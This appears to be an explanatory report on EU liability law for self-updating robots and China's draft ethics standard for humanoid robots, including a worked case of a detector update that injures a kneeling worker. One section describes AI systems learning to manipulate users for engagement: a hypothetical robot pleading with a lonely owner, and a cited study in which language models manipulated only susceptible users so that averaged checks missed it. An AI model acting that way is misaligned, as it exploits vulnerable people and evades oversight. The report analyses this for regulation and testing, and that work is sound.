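Walking robots lack standards too. None of the five planned ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots, including ISO 25785-1, had been published, according to a guide summarised in Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026). Fixed industrial arms do have published ISO standards, but publication alone does not create the legal presumption of conformity.

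The requirements apply even where no standard exists. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and to consider the state of science and technology. Two careful companies that follow this advice may still choose very different numbers of trials.

### Liability for software that keeps changing

Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

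The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the robot or on a remote server. It exempts free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a robot arm is still liable for the arm.

Under the EU's product liability directive, courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective. The Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, already included this requirement. The directive's introduction adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm.

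Manufacturers could traditionally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. This defence is no longer available if the defect comes from a software update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* notes that control includes the ability to supply updates, directly or through someone else. A company therefore stays exposed to liability for such defects for as long as it can update its robots remotely.

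Most people could not prove a defect inside a neural network without the manufacturer's records. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the case plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer may then try to rebut the presumption.

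A directive takes effect through national law, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for states to adopt it. EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, lists the measures each state has reported. If a state is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a company, but national courts would have to interpret their existing law in line with it as far as they could.

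### An arm updated in June that injures a worker in July

Suppose a manufacturer sells a robot arm with a built-in learned person detector in February 2027. An integrator, a company that combines machines into working installations, puts the arm in a packing station. In June, the manufacturer sends a new version of the detector, retrained to reduce needless stops. In July, a worker kneels to pick up a dropped box. The detector misses her, and the arm breaks her wrist.

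Later tests produce these figures:

| Detector | Standing people missed | Kneeling people missed |
|---|---|---|
| February version | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| June version | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 50 |

If 1% of approaches involve someone kneeling, the update reduced overall misses from about 10 to about 7 per 10,000 approaches. But it made the arm ten times as likely to miss someone kneeling.

The Machinery Regulation applied when the manufacturer sold the arm. If the detector counts as self-evolving, a notified body should have assessed it, but it is unsettled whether retraining at headquarters makes the detector self-evolving. After a type-examination, the manufacturer should report any design change that may affect compliance. It is less clear how far this duty applies to arms already sold.

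If the manufacturer had planned to update the detector, the June version was not a substantial modification. Otherwise, lawyers would have to argue over whether a detector that is better on average "increases an existing risk". The worker could argue that the relevant risk is the risk to people who kneel, but she would also have to show that the change required new protective devices, when restoring the February version might have been enough. Whether or not the update was a substantial modification, a manufacturer that has reason to believe a machine it sold does not comply must correct, withdraw or recall it, and must also inform the authorities if the machine is dangerous.

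The version log should still exist until June 2032. If the arm is self-evolving, the data on the detector's decisions should be kept until July 2028; otherwise, the law may not require that data at all. The worker has three years to bring a claim from the time she knows, or should know, of the injury, the defect and who is responsible, so the most useful evidence could be deleted before she sues. Her lawyer should ask the manufacturer to preserve it at once. The manufacturer might argue that logs kept "exclusively" to show compliance cannot be used in a civil claim. A court could answer that this wording limits the purpose for which the manufacturer must keep the data and does not restrict what a judge may order it to disclose.

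The worker's claim against the manufacturer looks strong. The manufacturer sold the arm after 9 December 2026, controlled the update, and could have foreseen that people in packing stations would kneel. The lower average is a weak answer, because she was entitled to expect an arm that could also detect her on the floor. The manufacturer could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, a defence that member states may restrict. This defence would probably fail, because a few hundred trials with a kneeling dummy would have revealed the problem.

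An integrator, who assembles machines into one installation, can count as the manufacturer of that installation. The worker could then claim against the integrator as well, and if both are liable, she can recover the full amount from either. The integrator would answer that the installation was safe at handover and that it had no control over the June update. Whether it kept enough control may depend on its contract, for instance on whether it could delay updates. Its position would be much worse if it had shortened the detection distance itself.

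The directive does not make an employer liable merely for using a defective machine. EU workplace law requires employers to assess risks and protect their staff, while national law determines what they owe after an accident. In Germany, for example, statutory accident insurance normally compensates the worker, and she can generally sue her employer only if it caused the injury intentionally. It is harder to decide whether the employer should have reassessed the station in June. Expecting this would be reasonable if the manufacturer had told the employer that the detector had changed, but not if the update arrived overnight with a note about "performance improvements".

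### Is anyone responsible for what a machine has learned?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines undermine the usual grounds for holding people responsible. We blame an operator or a manufacturer for a machine's behaviour because they could predict and control it. A machine that learns in use acquires rules that nobody wrote and its makers may be unable to predict. Matthias concluded that if nobody has enough control, it would be unjust to blame anyone, so society must either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

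One reply is that people still make the decisions that matter. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on the practices people choose, not on the technology alone. In the packing station, people chose the training pictures, decided which tests were sufficient and released the update. Someone who cannot predict what a network will do may still be to blame for releasing it without testing it on people who kneel.

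This reply works well for careless releases but is less convincing when everyone has been careful. If the detector had failed once in ten million approaches, under a combination of light and clothing that no reasonable test would include, it would be unfair to blame the engineers for that particular injury, though they did knowingly accept that some injuries would happen.

Product liability partly avoids the problem because it does not depend on blame. The manufacturer pays because it sold a defective product and can spread the cost over all its customers. But a product that fails once in ten million approaches may not be defective, and the defence for undiscoverable defects could protect the manufacturer in the cases that most resemble Matthias's. The worker would then depend on accident insurance, and a passer-by without it might receive nothing.

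### What the three laws leave out

None of the three laws sets how many trials a new version must pass or how much worse it may become at protecting one group. Nguyen and colleagues found that existing systems do not explicitly enforce a rule against losing safety-critical abilities. They propose measuring a safety-regression rate, which would track how much safety a robot loses through updates. A standard could turn that measure into a requirement, and such a requirement would have helped the kneeling worker.

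It is also unclear how far the Machinery Regulation protects people at home, because it excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner is clearly excluded, but a humanoid that carries hot pans may not be. If the humanoid is excluded, its manufacturer has to meet other product safety rules, which lack the regulation's specific limits on self-evolving behaviour. The regulation also exempts machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, which could cover some experimental robots that learn around staff.

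The Product Liability Directive helps only a little when the harm is not physical. It covers medically recognised psychological injury, so an owner could conceivably claim if a defective update to a companion robot made them ill. Ordinary grief over a withdrawn product would not qualify. A breach of privacy or an act of discrimination is not grounds for a claim on its own, so a visitor whom a robot filmed without permission has to rely on data protection law. The directive also gives no claim to a packer who loses her job to a robot arm that has no defect.

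## China's draft ethics standard for humanoid robots

Someone who grieves for a companion robot after the company withdraws it has no legal claim under European law. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wants to intervene earlier, with a mandatory national standard that would prohibit humanoid robots from encouraging emotional dependence.

The proposal is at an early stage. The ministry's notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), dated 2 December, invites comments from 3 to 9 December on plans for nine mandatory standards. One concerns ethical design, and others cover matters such as electrical and mechanical safety. The Bosnian report *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (N1, 2026) reports that the ministry is asking whether drafting should begin. Each project would have 18 months, so the ethics standard might not be ready before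 the middle of 2028.

The public will probably get another chance to comment. The Standardization Administration of China (2026) tells ministries to organise the drafting, consult and arrange a technical review in a notice about 29 other mandatory standards.

### What binds already

| Measure | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| National standard system for humanoid robots | February 2026 | A framework that organises future standards |
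| Rules for AI companion services | July 2026 | In force, written for chatbots |
| Guideline on building the standard system | August 2026 | Published as a draft for comment |
| First six national standards for humanoids | October 2026 | Issued as recommendations, effective April 2027 |
| Ethics guidelines for robot research | November 2026 | Guidance for developers |
| Nine mandatory standards, including ethics | December 2026 | Proposed |

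The February system has six parts, including one on safety and ethics, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026). It does not set any limits on robots. The August draft would add at least 100 key standards by 2028, including some on ethical requirements and social impact, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

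Under China's Standardization Law, companies may not make, sell or import products that fail a mandatory standard, but they are generally free to ignore a recommended one. The trade site RFID世界网 describes the first six humanoid standards as recommended (*首批六项人形机器人国标发布*, 2026). Beijing Daily (北京日报) reports that they include a suggested top speed of 0.5 m/s near people and a success rate of at least 90% when one arm picks up rigid objects (*从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”*, 2026). An inspector could check both with simple tests.

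### What an inspector could measure

The reported ethics provisions have no such numbers. Zhou Yuan and Zhang Zhongren (2026) list the provisions in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, written for the state news agency Xinhua. The tests in the table are suggested ways to check whether a robot meets each provision.

| Reported provision | A possible test | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| No encouragement of emotional dependence | Count pleas and guilt-inducing remarks when test users try to leave | Attachment that grows over months |
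| One-touch switch for the emotional mode | Time the response, and check that the mode stays off after a restart or update | Emotional habits that remain in other modes |
| Constant notice that it is a robot | Ask people with poor sight or hearing what they are dealing with | People who know it is a robot and grow attached anyway |
| Confirmation before intimate contact | Count touches without a "yes", and time the retreat after a "no" | A "yes" from someone who did not understand |
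| Informed consent for data use | Refuse consent and inspect what the robot still sends | Visitors whom nobody asked |
| Automatic protection in private spaces | Stage bathing and undressing with dummies, and count recorded frames | Rooms unlike those in the test |
| Irreversible erasure at disposal | Try to recover data from scrapped robots | Copies on servers, and models trained on the data |
| Unique, tamper-proof identity number | Try to alter the number or copy it to another robot | The software version that was running |
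| Duties for developers, makers and operators | Trace a staged accident to the company responsible | Harm that no company had a duty to prevent |

Press accounts of the draft differ on details that would change the tests. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) describes an identity notice that lasts as long as the robot is on, and data deletion within fixed time limits. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) describes a robot that reveals its identity when someone switches it on and data that is deleted at the user's request. A fixed limit is better for people who would never think to request deletion, such as a visitor filmed by a household robot.

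The emotional switch is the hardest of these provisions to build, because it assumes that emotional behaviour sits in its own part of the software, as programmed facial expressions might. If one network has learned all of the robot's speech and gestures, the company may be able to switch off its smile but not its habit of sounding hurt. To check for this, inspectors would have to compare whole conversations with the switch on and off.

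The contact rule is more original. In HeadTopics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots*, Nancy Dai, who studies human-AI interaction at City University of Hong Kong, welcomes it because everyday encounters with AI have so far rarely involved touch. The rule will be difficult to apply in care work. Someone a robot helps out of bed every morning may not want to confirm each touch, and a person with advanced dementia may be unable to.

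### Do people become dependent on robots?

Most trials of companion robots have looked for benefits, and several have found them. *The Psychosocial Effects of a Companion Robot* (Robinson et al., 2013) reports a trial of Paro, a robotic seal that responds to touch and sound, with 40 residents of a New Zealand care facility. Loneliness fell among residents who had sessions with Paro, compared with those who kept to their usual activities.

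In a larger trial, Moyle and colleagues (2017) compared Paro with the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and with usual care, among 415 people with dementia in Australia. Residents talked to and looked at the working robot more. However, the three groups did not differ on a standard scale of agitation, and some of the benefit in mood also appeared with the switched-off seal.

A robot can also help people interact with each other. Scassellati and colleagues (2018) placed robots in the homes of 12 autistic children for a month of daily half-hour sessions. The children became better at sharing attention with adults, even when the robot was not there. The study had no control group, so the robot may not have caused all of the improvement, but a crude limit on companionship could prevent results like this.

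Evidence of harm from robots is thinner. In the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, some people left a robot on because it begged them to, but the experiment doesn't establish that people become dependent on robots that plead. In December 2024, the American company Embodied told owners of Moxie, its $800 companion robot for children, that it was closing and that the robots would probably stop working. Some parents posted videos of their children crying, but we can't tell from these how common or lasting the distress was. There still seem to be no long studies of people who live with humanoids.

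Software companions have been around for longer and have many more users, but they are only indirect evidence about robots because a chatbot has no body and cannot follow a person around the home, though people can carry it everywhere.

De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to a companion program eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 3% credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. These are self-reports without a comparison group, but a regulator would be reckless to ignore them.

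Heavy chatbot use looks worse for people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used a chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random but not the amount of use, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

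Updates can also distress users. After Replika removed erotic role play in early 2023, De Freitas and colleagues studied users' reactions and found that many felt their companion had become someone else, and some mourned it. A ban on encouraging dependence would not help users who were already attached. They would need notice of the change, and perhaps a way to keep the old version.

### How a robot can learn to hold attention

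A robot can come to make people dependent without anyone programming it to. Suppose its software earns one point for every minute somebody talks to it, and at bedtime it can say either "Good night" or "Please don't leave me alone". After "Good night", people talk for one more minute. After the plea, a lonely woman stays for eight minutes, while anyone with company waiting finds it irritating and leaves at once.

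If one user in ten is lonely and the robot cannot tell which, the plea earns an average of 0.8 minutes and "Good night" earns 1, so training favours "Good night". A robot that can recognise the lonely woman learns to plead only with her. If she then sees her friends less, she has more evenings free for the robot, and it earns more points.

Williams and colleagues observed this kind of targeting in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), where they trained language models on approval from simulated users. Even when only about 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to manipulate those users and behaved properly with the rest. An inspector who averaged over all users might see almost nothing wrong.

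Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation* reports that China's science ministry bars developers from making longer use or stronger attachment a goal of optimisation. This rules out the score in this example, but it would be harder to apply to a score based on cheerful ratings or renewed subscriptions, which could teach a robot the same plea. Training a robot only on folded shirts would be much less likely to teach it.

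Testers should therefore look at behaviour as well as the stated goal. De Freitas and colleagues did something similar with software in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps and found manipulative replies to more than a third. In their experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. A robot's maker could script farewells for actors playing both sociable and isolated users, and repeat the test after every update.

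Measuring dependence itself takes longer. A robot updated weekly would go through four versions during a four-week study like Fang and colleagues', so the result would not measure dependence on any single version.

### Nothing reported on learning after sale

None of the reported provisions governs what a humanoid learns after its sale or how a company must test an update. A robot could pass every factory test of how it responds when a user says goodbye, and later learn in the user's home to plead with them to stay. The standard is meant to cover the robot's whole life, so the drafters could still add rules for learning and updates after sale.

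Two other Chinese documents come closer. Under the science ministry's guidelines, developers of robots that keep learning should consider whether the learning weakens human oversight, and set points at which a person must confirm an action. But the guidelines are for research and development and, according to N1, are not a mandatory product standard.

The second is a standard for managing humanoids over their whole life, described in Zhou Yuan's *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (2026). The standard gives each robot a 29-character identity code. A repairer who replaces a key part needs authorisation and must link the code to the robot again and retest it. The description does not mention any such duty for a new control policy, although a new policy can change a robot's behaviour more than a new part does. The EU's Machinery Regulation does mention self-evolving behaviour. A simple addition to the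 Chinese standard would be to record each software version under the robot's code and require a retest when it changes.

### Who writes the rules, and who sees the data

Several robot makers, including UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot, are helping to draft the ethics standard. They know what their machines can do, but they also have a commercial interest in the rules. Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026) reports that in June UBTech unveiled humanoid companions with silicone skin that can reproduce and recognise more than 20 emotional states, priced at up to about $137,000. A company with such a product should not be the one to decide how much companionship is excessive. The drafters named so far also include public bodies and universities, but no organisation of care-home residents or disabled people.

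Eastern Eye also reports that the draft says basic companionship should not be behind a paywall. Xinhua's summary mentions only "social fairness", so this detail is uncertain. The rule would be valuable because a company could otherwise charge people more to see a robot they already miss.

China has shown that it can make companies change companion software. The July rules target emotional dependence on chatbots and bar companion services for minors, according to Hindustan Times' *China proposes rules to prevent people from getting emotionally attached*. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent then removed intimate role play from some of their chatbots. An inspector can easily check whether a feature has been removed, but would find it much harder to check whether a robot has subtly encouraged someone to stay at home.

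An earlier draft of those rules set out more precise duties. Sing Tao (星岛), in *人工智能︱用户图自残须真人接管对话 网信办规范拟人化互动服务* (2025), reports that the draft required providers to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, have a human take over if a user spoke of suicide, and recognise extreme emotions and signs of addiction. To recognise these signs in a home, a robot would have to monitor its owner's moods, so protecting owners from dependence could considerably reduce their privacy.

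State access to the data would increase the privacy risk. By June, the platform that issues the identity codes had registered more than 28,000 robots. Xie Shaofeng, chair of the technical committee behind it, argues that without trustworthy records nobody can tell a user's mistake from a defect. He is right about accidents, but officials who obtained both a robot's code and its recordings could also link those recordings to a household. None of the reported provisions limits what officials may see, and China's National Intelligence Law already requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. Encryption protects face scans from thieves, but an authority that can make the company decrypt them could still see them.

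The government may also have its own reasons to discourage attachment to robots. 聯合新聞網's *怕人類愛上機器人？*, a Taiwanese report, notes that some researchers link the proposal to China's falling marriage and birth rates. If that concern shaped the definition of "excessive", a housebound widower could lose company that does him good. The drafters could reduce this risk by basing the definition on signs of harm, such as repeated failed attempts to cut down, rather than on hours of use or type of relationship.
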